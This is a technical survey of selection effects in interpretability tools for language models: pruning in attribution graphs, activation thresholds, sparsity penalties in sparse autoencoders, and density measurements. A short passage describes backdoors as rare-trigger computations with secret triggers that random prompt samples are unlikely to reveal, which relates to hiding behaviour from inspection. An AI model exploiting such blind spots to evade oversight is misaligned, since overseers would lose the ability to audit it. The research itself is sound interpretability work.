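# Selection effects from pruning and thresholding in interpretability tools

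## How interpretability tools turn a model's activity into a short explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, step by step. Even for a short sentence, a large language model generates far more internal numbers than anyone could read, so interpretability tools keep a small part of the model's activity, discard the rest, and present what remains as an explanation. If the rule for what to keep favours some kinds of computation over others, the explanation will differ from the model in a systematic way, which is called a selection effect.

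The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* gives an example that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond holds any smaller ones. If small fish slip through the net, the catch is no evidence either way, and more fishing only brings in more long fish. Random noise is more like a few accidental tears in the net, which lose long and short fish alike. The catch would shrink, but its mix of sizes would stay roughly right, and more fishing would improve the estimate.

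### Layers, activations and mixed neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. It consists of many attention heads, and each head assigns weights, called its attention pattern, to the positions it can draw from. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately using many simple units called neurons. The values that all these parts compute for a given input are the model's activations.

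Each part of the model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later parts take their input from it. At the end, the model converts the total into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

Interpreting a network by noting what each neuron responds to often works badly, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more concepts than that has to let some directions overlap. A reading along one direction then includes traces of the others, which is called interference. The arrangement works as long as most concepts are absent from most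 inputs, because concepts with overlapping directions then seldom occur together. Neurons with mixed responses do not prove superposition, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that directions at right angles also produce such neurons if the directions don't line up with the neurons.

### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a small second network that takes the model's activations at one place, *h*, and makes two calculations:

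*z* = *f*(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Training sets the numbers in *E*, *D*, *b* and *c*, and the function *f* turns low values into zero. Each entry of *z* is the activity of one feature, a direction in the model's activity that is meant to stand for one concept, and *ĥ* approximates *h* using the few active features. Training brings *ĥ* closer to *h* while keeping most of *z* at zero. *z* is much longer than *h* so that each concept can have its own entry, often by a factor of 32 or more according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper describing free software for this kind of analysis. The set of features is called the dictionary, and the difference between *h* and *ĥ* is the reconstruction error.

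A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations it is given. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Many features can be active without affecting the output, so researchers need a way to find the ones that do affect it. Ablation sets a part's activity to zero or to its average over many inputs, then reruns the model to see what changes. Patching replaces the activity with its value on another input. Both need a separate run for every part tested, which Hanna and colleagues note takes a lot of compute even for small models. Attribution takes less compute. It works backwards through the network to estimate how much one part contributed to another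 or to the output, and a single backward pass covers many parts.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether a dictionary is necessary. They tested subject–verb agreement in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B and recovered nearly all of the behaviour from about 200 MLP neurons. Working without a dictionary avoids its reconstruction error but still involves selection, because they found those neurons by ranking all the MLP neurons by attribution and keeping the highest-ranked ones.

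### One prompt from start to finish

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the pipeline, developed at Anthropic, that much later work builds on. Teams from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, among others, have since helped to replicate and extend it, according to Neuronpedia, which hosts the resulting graphs. In one of the paper's examples, a small 18-layer research model is given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the made-up organisation's acronym with "DAG".

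The team first replaced the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The largest one they trained for this model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Errors of that size accumulate across layers. When run on its own, the replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, from which the team had removed the easy cases.

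To correct the transcoders' errors on the prompt under study, the team measured the gap between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version at each layer and token, then added it back as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also froze the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that keep the residual stream in range, at their values from the original run. The substitute model then matches the original's activations and logits exactly on that one prompt, but partly because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoders miss. Error nodes feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them, and nobody can interpret them. This gap is tolerable in many graphs, but in one, where the model refused a prompt asking for malware in scrambled spelling, the team could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

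With the MLPs replaced and attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. It comes down to a multiplication:

edge from *s* to *t* = (activity of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

A source feature with activity 3 and a weight of 0.5 to its target adds 1.5 to the target's input. The target is active if the sum of all its incoming edges exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph shows these edges for a whole prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. In the acronym graph, three main paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letter in the right place, then to a group of features that the researchers labelled "say DAG", and then to the output.

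That description already leaves out nearly everything in the graph. About a hundred features are active on each token, each may have edges to many later features, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Some newer transcoders allow more active features; *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allows 360 per token. Ameisen and colleagues therefore score nodes and edges by their influence on the output and prune those with low scores. Their default settings typically keep a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500, and lose roughly 20% of the behaviour explained.

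Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain even after pruning, and a person then sorts them by hand. In one example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for an acronym, so the researchers merged the three into one box, called a supernode. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. Their finished diagrams also leave out parts they considered boring, even necessary ones, such as the "this is a math problem" features in a sum. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams account for.

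The last step is to intervene on the original model. For the acronym, the team reversed the sign of a group's activity and checked whether the groups downstream of it weakened. Suppressing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected from the graph, but suppressing "say _A" hardly changed the output until the team made the intervention five times as strong. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports a more striking case. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but it answered "Sacramento" when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones. This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, but much weaker evidence that the explanation is complete, because researchers can only intervene on features they have found.

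### Where activity drops out

The software that other researchers now use makes some cuts before pruning starts. *circuit-tracer* by default traces back only from the ten likeliest next tokens, or from those that make up 95% of the probability if they are fewer. To save memory, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential features, on the grounds that the others are unlikely to matter. In rough order, the points of discarding are these:

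| Point in the pipeline | What stays | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the dictionary | Patterns that have a feature | Everything else, which lands in error nodes |
| Activation threshold | Features active on the prompt | Inactive features, including any that another feature held down |
| Freezing attention | Information that moved between tokens | The reason it moved there |
| Choice of outputs | The likeliest next tokens | Influences on every other token |
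| Cap on features | The most influential few thousand | The remainder, before pruning begins |
| Pruning | High-scoring nodes and edges | Low-scoring ones, however many there are |
| Labelling | A short description, drawn mostly from the texts that activate a feature most | What the feature does when weakly active |
| Grouping and drawing | Supernodes that a researcher picks | Differences within a group, and parts that look routine |

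Researchers add another filter when they choose which cases to publish. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases "a biased sample". Readers who know the method from its published examples have therefore mostly seen it applied to computations it handles well.

### Frozen attention as an omission by design

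Freezing attention belongs in the table, but it causes a different kind of loss from most of the other entries. It excludes how attention patterns form on every prompt, however large the effect. Ameisen and colleagues state this in advance, so readers won't take the omission as evidence that nothing was there. Pruning is supposed to cover all the features in the graph, but it removes some of them because of their scores.

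Even a deliberate omission can mislead someone who forgets about it. "National" has hardly any influence in the acronym graph, and the team guesses that the word acts mainly by shaping attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain. The problem is clearer with a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku picks option B, 1945, and the graph traces the answer back to the tokens around the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team found many prompts like this where the graphs were close to useless.

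In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each end of the link. On this same question, they found heads that attend to tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe another remedy, from the research group OpenMOSS, which replaces the attention layers with sparse heads. These heads appear as nodes in the graph, each with a list of the features that explain where it attends. This remedy adds its own selection step, because under the design in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), only a few of the many replacement heads are active on each token.

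## Diffuse, redundant, suppressive and rare computations

How much of an effect pruning or thresholding discards depends on how the effect is divided among the model's parts. Suppose that on some prompt a model raises the logit of its chosen token by 10, and that its parts' contributions add up to this total. Three parts contribute 2 each, and a hundred others contribute 0.04 each. Together, the hundred weak parts contribute 4, or 40% of the effect, although each contributes only 0.4%.

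A tool that keeps the ten largest contributions will list the three strong parts and seven of the weak ones, for a total of 6.28. The missing 3.72 comes entirely from weak parts. Because the weak parts are all the same size, the choice of seven is arbitrary. A longer list raises the total slowly, to 6.68 with 20 parts, 8 with 53 and 9 with 78.

Whether this matters depends on the question. If the runner-up token started level with the chosen token and gained only 5, the ten listed parts are enough to explain the model's choice. If it gained 8, the model would have picked it without the weak parts, so an explanation that leaves them out can't account for the choice.

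Many small contributions add up to a large effect only if most of them have the same sign. If 100 weak parts each add 0.04, they total 4. If 50 add 0.04 and the other 50 subtract it, they cancel, and dropping all 100 doesn't change the total. If their signs are random, the total typically has a magnitude of about 0.04 × √100 = 0.4, a tenth of what it is when they agree. A long tail of small scores is therefore weak evidence that a tool has lost anything. Checking requires summing the tail, preferably on the prompt being studied, because parts that cancel on most prompts may add up on another. Pruning can also create an effect by removing only one side of a cancellation. Dropping only the 50 negative parts, for example, would leave a total of 2.

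### Four ways to depend on many parts

The hundred weak parts that agree are an example of a diffuse computation, whose effect is the sum of many small contributions. The same 4 units could depend on the model's parts in other ways.

A computation is redundant when several parts can each carry it out, so that removing one changes little. Suppose two parts each compute a value of 4, and the model adds the larger value to its output. Removing either part changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 4.

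A suppressive computation works by keeping another part of the model inactive. Suppose a logit is 10, and an inactive part would subtract 4 from it if active. That part activates when its inputs total more than zero. A suppressor contributes −5 and the other inputs contribute 3, so the total is −2 and the part stays inactive. Without the suppressor, the part would activate and the logit would fall to 6. A part that lowers the logit directly shows up as an ordinary negative contribution, but the suppressor acts through an inactive part, which has no node in an attribution graph.

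A rare-trigger computation runs only on inputs that are rare or absent in the data examined. Suppose the 4 appears only when the prompt contains a certain string. If one prompt in a million contains it, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including at least one. A backdoor is a rare-trigger computation that someone deliberately trains into a model, with a trigger they keep secret.

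| Kind | Effect of removing one part | Effect of removing all the parts involved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Output falls by 0.04 | Output falls by 4 |
| Redundant | None | Output falls by 4 |
| Suppressive | Output falls by 4 if the part is the suppressor | None, because the part it held down has gone too |
| Rare-trigger | None without the trigger | None without the trigger |

Diffuse and redundant computations are easy to confuse because removing one part of either has little effect. A computation is diffuse if the losses from removing each part alone add up to the loss from removing the whole group, as when a hundred parts account for 0.04 each and 4 together. It is redundant if removing either of two parts alone causes no loss but removing both does.

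The difference between diffuse and redundant computations can be described with the logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In an ADDER gate, the inputs to a node contribute separately and their effects add up. A diffuse computation is an ADDER gate with many small inputs. A redundant computation is an OR gate, in which any one input is enough. The paper also defines an AND gate, in which the node has its effect only if every input is present, so removing any one input removes the whole effect.

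Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness keeps every input to an ADDER gate but only one input to each OR gate. Trimming a diffuse computation, which the ADDER gate represents, therefore lowers faithfulness, and a careful researcher can measure the drop. Trimming an OR gate's spare inputs doesn't lower faithfulness, so researchers can't tell from the score that a backup is missing.

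### Spread over neurons but compact as a direction

Some computations look diffuse only because of the units used to list them. Suppose the hundred weak parts are neurons that always rise and fall together in fixed proportions, so that their joint pattern is a single direction in the model's activity. A dictionary with a feature for that direction replaces a hundred entries of 0.04 with one entry of 4. The whole list now has four entries, and the computation that the top-ten list mostly missed ranks first.

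A single direction can usefully describe a hundred neurons only if their activations rise and fall together across many prompts. On any single prompt, one can always draw a direction through the activations, but that explains nothing. If the neurons respond to a hundred different conditions, describing them takes about a hundred directions, and no choice of features will shorten the list on a prompt that meets all the conditions.

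Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a good example of compactness in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. To find where the model represents the sum, the researchers looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream. They wanted swapping the activity along those directions between two prompts to swap the results too. Just after layer 18, this worked almost every time. It took eight directions for months and weekdays, and sixteen for hours and ordinary sums. Those were the largest numbers they tried, but they are small compared with the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

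Within this small space, the model represents the sum as positions on several circles. A number *n* sits at the angle 2π*n*/*T* on a circle with period *T*. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. A circle with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even, and one with period 100 gives its rough size. The team traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. These neurons form clusters that each handle one period. To steer the model's answer along the circles, however, the team had to scale the activity up tenfold, which they take as a sign that these features alone may not fully override what later layers compute.

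Whether a computation looks diffuse depends on the units used to describe it, even inside a single MLP, so a claim that it is diffuse is incomplete unless the units are specified. The MLP first computes a value for each neuron and then mixes these values into its output. Arora and colleagues traced subject–verb agreement at both points, and the circuits they built from neuron values were about a hundred times smaller than those built from output coordinates. They suggest this is because the MLP applies its threshold-like function to each neuron separately, which encourages computations to line up with single neurons, while nothing encourages them to line up with output coordinates.

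### Two measurements of density

Most circuits in the literature explain a narrow task that researchers chose in advance, so they provide little evidence of how diffuse a model's computation is on ordinary text. A team at Universitat Pompeu Fabra tried to measure this directly in two studies, published in January and May 2026, which reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Both studies treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the states of each token before and after each attention and MLP block. Each edge is a vector that one state contributes to another: what one attention head moves from one token to another, what a whole MLP adds at one token, or what the residual stream carries forward. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and an input of 100 tokens, this makes about 5 million edges. The team selected a subgraph, called a trace, set every other edge to zero, and compared the resulting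 next-token probabilities *P′* with the original ones, *P*:

error = ½ Σ |*P*(token) − *P′*(token)|

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The error is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. If the model gives one token 60% and another 40%, and the trace gives them 80% and 20%, the error is 0.2 even though the same token ranks first in both. This test is therefore much stricter than checking whether the top token stays the same.

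In *Sparse or Dense?* (January 2026), Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, each about 20 words long. They scored each edge by the size of its vector, worked backwards from the final state, and kept every connected edge that scored above a fixed threshold. As they lowered the threshold and the trace grew, the error fell roughly in a straight line, with no point at which a small core of edges was suddenly enough. For the open model OLMo 2 7B, a trace with 30% of the edges reproduced at most the tokens that make up the top 20% of the probability. They found no evidence of pervasive sparse computation.

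By May, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) had changed the search. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, they scored each edge by dividing its size by the total size of all the edges entering the same node. Starting from the final state, they repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge within reach until the trace hit a set size. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, several of them from the earlier study, on inputs of about 40 words. This time they reported "pervasive sparsity". A trace with 0.1% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely token, and 1% recovered the tokens that hold the top 40 to 60% of the probability.

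The May result should carry more weight because it shows that a small trace can reproduce the output, whereas a poor result from a 30% trace may only mean that the search kept the wrong edges. According to the January study, a better search might lower its estimates. One plausible reason for the change is that vectors in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer, so a fixed threshold favours late edges. Scoring edges relative to their own node removes that advantage. In the model the team examined most closely, early and early-middle layers supplied about 80% of the edges in the 0.1% core. If this explanation is right, the apparent density in January was partly a selection effect of the measuring method.

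Even the May figures may be too high. Arora and colleagues compared methods for ranking edges on a benchmark where a perfect method scores 0 and random choice scores 0.74. Information flow routes, the method that both density studies adapt, scored 0.59, and Arora and colleagues' own method scored 0.08. The comparison is indirect, because the Barcelona team replaced the original way of scoring edges with vector size, which did better in the team's own tests.

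The May study still leaves a tail of weak edges. Beyond 1% of the edges, each addition improves the match only slightly, and recovering much more than 60% of the probability takes about ten times as many edges. The running example has the same pattern, in which a few strong parts can determine the top answer and many weak ones supply the rest. Even a trace with only 1% of the edges is large, since 1% of 5 million is 50,000.

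The amount of computation also varies with the input. In the May study, tiny traces reproduced the output almost perfectly when the model was confident, while uncertain predictions and rare words tended to require larger ones. The same inputs tended to require large traces across different models, with an average correlation of 0.52. Circuit researchers usually choose prompts that the model answers correctly, and often confidently, so their examples probably make computation look sparser than it is on ordinary text.

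### A circuit of 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues reached a much more favourable result for sparse explanations, but asked a narrower question. Their test sentences come from four templates. One example is "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". For each template, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. They measured how far the logit of the correct verb form exceeded that of the wrong one. They set neurons outside the circuit to their average value over the dataset and let attention run as usual. Under these conditions, about 200 neurons were enough, out of more than 10,000 in each of 32 layers.

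Even so, the scores have a long tail. For the template with the secretaries, the published list of top neurons has 82 entries at the last word before the verb. The ten highest scores add up to about 2.7, and the other 72, a dozen of them negative, add up to about 3.5. These sums overlap somewhat, because neurons in earlier layers act partly through later ones, but a top-ten list would probably leave out much of the effect.

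For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the team kept only neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the total. They picked 23 of the remaining 257 neurons, all with meaningful descriptions, for the final diagram. The same threshold would remove all hundred weak parts in the running example, since each supplies only 0.4%. The team also excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active across every dataset and seemed to carry no information specific to the task.

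| | Kervadec and colleagues, May 2026 | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One head's link between two tokens, or a whole MLP at one token | One neuron at one token |
| Removed parts become | Zero | Their average |
| Behaviour to reproduce | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Gap between two forms of one verb |
| Size of the sparse part | 0.1% of edges for the top token, 1% for 40–60% of the probability | About 200 neurons for nearly all of the gap |

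The two results are compatible because they mostly concern different components. Attention supplies over 99% of the edges in the density graphs, so a trace with 1% of the edges mainly shows that most attention links are dispensable and gives little information about MLPs. In the core of the model shown in detail, about a fifth of the edges are MLPs. If the same proportions held in the graph with 5 million edges, the core would have about 1,000 MLP edges, nearly a third of all those in the graph. Each MLP edge bundles more than 10,000 neurons, and the method can't show whether a few or most of them matter. The neuron study covers the neurons inside MLPs, but not attention.

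The baseline also affects how sparse a computation appears. Suppose each weak part in the running example contributes 0.04 on this prompt and 0.03 on the average prompt, while the strong parts average zero. Keeping only the strong parts and setting the others to zero gives an output of 6 out of 10. Setting the others to their averages instead adds 3, for an output of 9. Faithfulness is then measured from the output with every part at its average, which is 3, so the circuit scores (9 − 3) / (10 − 3), or about 86%. The same three parts scored 60% with the zero baseline. Averages are a reasonable baseline for studying what distinguishes one prompt from another, but they hide computations that run at a similar level on every prompt.

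The choice of which behaviour to explain matters at least as much. A neuron that raises the logits of "have" and "has" equally doesn't change the gap between them, but it changes their probabilities relative to every other word. A circuit can therefore explain nearly all of the model's choice between two verbs while omitting much of what the model computed on the same sentence. The May study and the neuron study differ in ways like this, so their findings disagree little about the models themselves.

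### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is a harder test for sparse explanations, because each answer depends on the combined effects of many neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It found many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, some of which slightly raise the logits of answers that fit the pattern. One neuron, for example, is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. The study found no single procedure like the column subtraction that children learn.

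Crude rules like this can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose a second neuron promotes numbers ending in 8 and a third promotes numbers between 140 and 160. Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all three, so it gets the largest total. Looking at just one of these neurons would reveal very little about why the model answered 158.

The researchers needed the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in all, to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on one arithmetic operation. That is only about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, but the circuit is 16 times the size of the one for verb agreement. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to a recognisable rule.

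When the team removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the prompts where it applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because neurons don't always respond when their rule applies, and partly because each prompt draws on several rules, so the others still favour the right answer. The contributions may simply add up, which can look like redundancy because accuracy changes only when the correct answer loses its lead. In the running example, with a runner-up at 5, removing one strong part lowers the output from 10 to 8 and leaves the choice unchanged. A researcher who recorded only the chosen token, and not the logits, would miss the loss of 2 and might conclude that the part had a backup.

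The model's mistakes suggest that small contributions matter. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. If success depends on such small differences in total support, pruning many small contributions could change the model's answer.

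This result is probably compatible with the compact sums that Feucht and colleagues found in a closely related model, because the two studies cover different parts of the computation. The 28 neurons are in one layer, where the model forms the sum, while the 3,200 neurons span the second half of the network and include many that help turn a result into a particular number token. The tasks also differ. One study used addition with numbers up to 100, and the other used four operations with numbers up to 1,000. Arithmetic is probably compact where the model forms the sum and more diffuse on the way to the answer. A dictionary with the right features could therefore make the sum easy to read but still leave many small rules for the steps that follow.

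The lower-ranked neurons also seem to differ in kind from the top ones. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations in three formats (bare arithmetic, Python code and word problems) and ranked the important neurons separately for each. The three lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Neurons further down the lists were increasingly specific to one format.

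With attention and the first 16 layers intact, keeping 100 to 500 of the shared neurons per layer gave nearly full faithfulness for addition and subtraction. Faithfulness for multiplication and division improved more gradually as the circuit grew. When the model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But a short list taken from the top of such a ranking would favour computations the formats share and omit more of those the model uses only for code or only for word problems.

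## Sparsity penalties and activation thresholds

Whatever a dictionary drops can reach an attribution graph only inside an error node, so no later step can turn it back into something readable. Most of this loss happens because training has to keep nearly all features at zero. The simplest way to do that, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use as their baseline, is to train the SAE to minimise

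loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ *zᵢ*

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all feature activations, and *λ* sets its weight. A transcoder can use the same loss, with the MLP's output in place of *h*.

### Why weak parts vanish

Suppose the features' directions all have length one and are at right angles to each other. The loss then splits into a separate cost for each feature. If a concept is present with strength *x* and the SAE gives it activity *z*, the cost is

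(*x* − *z*)² + *λz*

The slope of this cost is −2(*x* − *z*) + *λ*, which is zero at *z* = *x* − *λ*/2. If *x* is smaller than *λ*/2, this value is negative, but activities can't be negative, so the lowest cost is at *z* = 0. An encoder can produce these values by subtracting *λ*/2 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. The penalty therefore makes every strong feature too weak by *λ*/2, an effect known as shrinkage, and deletes every feature weaker than *λ*/2.

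Suppose each part in the running example is a feature whose strength equals what it adds to the logit, and *λ* is 0.1. The three strong parts shrink from 2 to 1.95 each. The hundred weak parts, at 0.04 each, are below the cutoff of 0.05 and are set to zero. The rebuilt sum is 5.85 instead of 10. Shrinkage accounts for 0.15 of the missing 4.15, and the lost weak parts for the other 4.

The penalty would remove much less if the weak parts always rose and fell together. Their joint direction would have a strength of √(100 × 0.04²) = 0.4, well above the cutoff. The penalty would lower that to 0.35, and the group's contribution to the logit would fall from 4 to 3.5 instead of to zero. So the penalty does the most damage to weak parts that vary independently, because no single feature can represent them.

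### High scores with much of the effect missing

Researchers usually evaluate a dictionary by the fraction of variance it explains, which barely reflects this loss. In the example, the squared activity is 3 × 2² + 100 × 0.04² = 12.16 and the squared error is 3 × 0.05² + 100 × 0.04² = 0.1675, so the SAE explains about 98.6% of the squared activity while losing 41.5% of the effect on the logit. The fraction of variance explained is the same calculation with the average activation subtracted first.

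The two figures differ so much because of squaring. A total effect of 4 contributes 16 to the sum of squares if it comes from one part, but only 0.16 if a hundred parts share it equally, and 0.0016 if ten thousand do. A squared error of *E* spread over *n* equal parts can therefore hide a total effect of √(*nE*), so a high explained-variance score gives little information about how much diffuse computation is missing.

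Scores based on behaviour can also overstate a dictionary's quality if the baseline is poor. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. A common score compares the resulting rise in prediction error with the rise from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing a whole layer raises the error so much that even a bad reconstruction scores well. The SAE recovered 98.2% of performance by this score, but the modified model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

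A direction's variance can overstate or understate its importance to the model. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and others that split concept directions into a small component, built from directions with a strong influence on the model's word choices, and a remainder. The small component held 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The survey also covers an older experiment in which the highest-variance direction at one site had no function after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features to represent that direction, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two.

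### Thresholds that leave strong features alone

Newer designs avoid penalizing features for their strength. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and passes its full value through if it exceeds that threshold. One version adds a fixed penalty *λ* for each active feature. Keeping a feature then adds *λ* to the loss and dropping it adds *x*², so the feature stays only if *x* is greater than √*λ*, or about 0.32 when *λ* is 0.1. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues combine JumpReLU with a penalty that rises with activity and then levels off. Shrinking a strong feature therefore barely reduces its penalty, while the penalty on weak features is still roughly proportional to their strength.

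TopK has no sparsity penalty and keeps the *k* most active features on each token. BatchTopK ranks features across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can keep more features than others. After training, a single threshold replaces the ranking.

| Method | Rebuilt sum in the running example | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, *λ* = 0.1 | 5.85 | Weak features, and a slice of every strong one |
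| JumpReLU, thresholds between 0.04 and 2 | 6 | Features below their own threshold |
| TopK, *k* = 10 | 6.28 | Everything ranked below tenth, however much the token contains |
| BatchTopK | 6 if the shared threshold is above 0.04, 10 if it is below | Features that are weak compared with those on other tokens |

These designs mostly prevent shrinkage. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing which features were active and then adjusting their strengths for the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in SAEs with an L1 penalty but not in TopK ones. The adjustment closed only part of the accuracy gap between the two designs, so the L1 penalty had also reduced accuracy in other ways. In the running example, correcting the strengths recovers just 0.15 of the missing 4.15.

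Reconstructions can still be too small without shrinkage. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, were about 10% shorter than the original activations. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, found that the best factor for rescaling reconstructions from the same collection was close to one. Both results probably arise because the SAEs give the features they keep about the right strength but leave others out. If an activation has strengths of 4 and 3 along two directions at right angles, its length is 5. Dropping the 3 leaves a reconstruction of length 4, and no rescaling will bring it closer to the original.

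TopK has its own bias because it uses the same number of features on every token, which Gao and colleagues call probably suboptimal. It keeps some features that hardly matter on simple tokens and drops some that do matter on complicated ones. Kervadec and colleagues found that uncertain predictions and rare words tend to need more of the model's computation, so a fixed *k* probably leaves out the most in those cases.

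Thresholds are useful because low readings are often interference. Gao and colleagues found that TopK features were easier to describe, and attributed this to the removal of small activations. Descriptions built from simple text patterns caught over 1.5 times as many of a TopK feature's activations as of an L1 feature's, with only slightly more false alarms. But a cutoff on size also removes weak signals, because size alone doesn't distinguish them from interference.

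### Sparse features that stand for the wrong thing

Sparsity penalties can also hide strong signals through what researchers call absorption. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". On "short", both should be active with a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2*λ*. But if the S direction is added to the direction of the "short" feature, the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive on that word. The reconstruction is exactly as good, but the penalty falls to *λ*, or to about 1.4*λ* if it also accounts for the greater length of the combined direction.

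Shi and colleagues describe a test of this by Chanin and others in Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words starting with S generally worked well but did not activate on "short". Ablating the feature for "short" cut the correct letter's lead over the other letters by more than 6 logits, while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. The model used the first-letter information, but someone watching the "starts with S" feature would have missed it. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. These rates come from a first-letter spelling task and depend on hand-set cutoffs, so they may not apply to other concepts.

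*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an SAE learns wrong features if its L0, the average number of active features per token, is set incorrectly. Many papers instead treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from five known concepts, each present 40% of the time, so an average input contained two. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and its features for the four concepts each mixed in some of the fifth. When the correlations were negative, the features mixed in a negative amount of the fifth concept instead. In a language model, they suggest, a feature for French poetry could include a meaningless negative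 component of Harry Potter.

Mixing lowers the error because an SAE with too few active features can't give every concept its own feature. If each feature also includes a little of whatever usually occurs alongside its concept, it recovers some of what is missing. A larger test had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average, but allowed only five active features. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73 and an SAE with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction at equal sparsity would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

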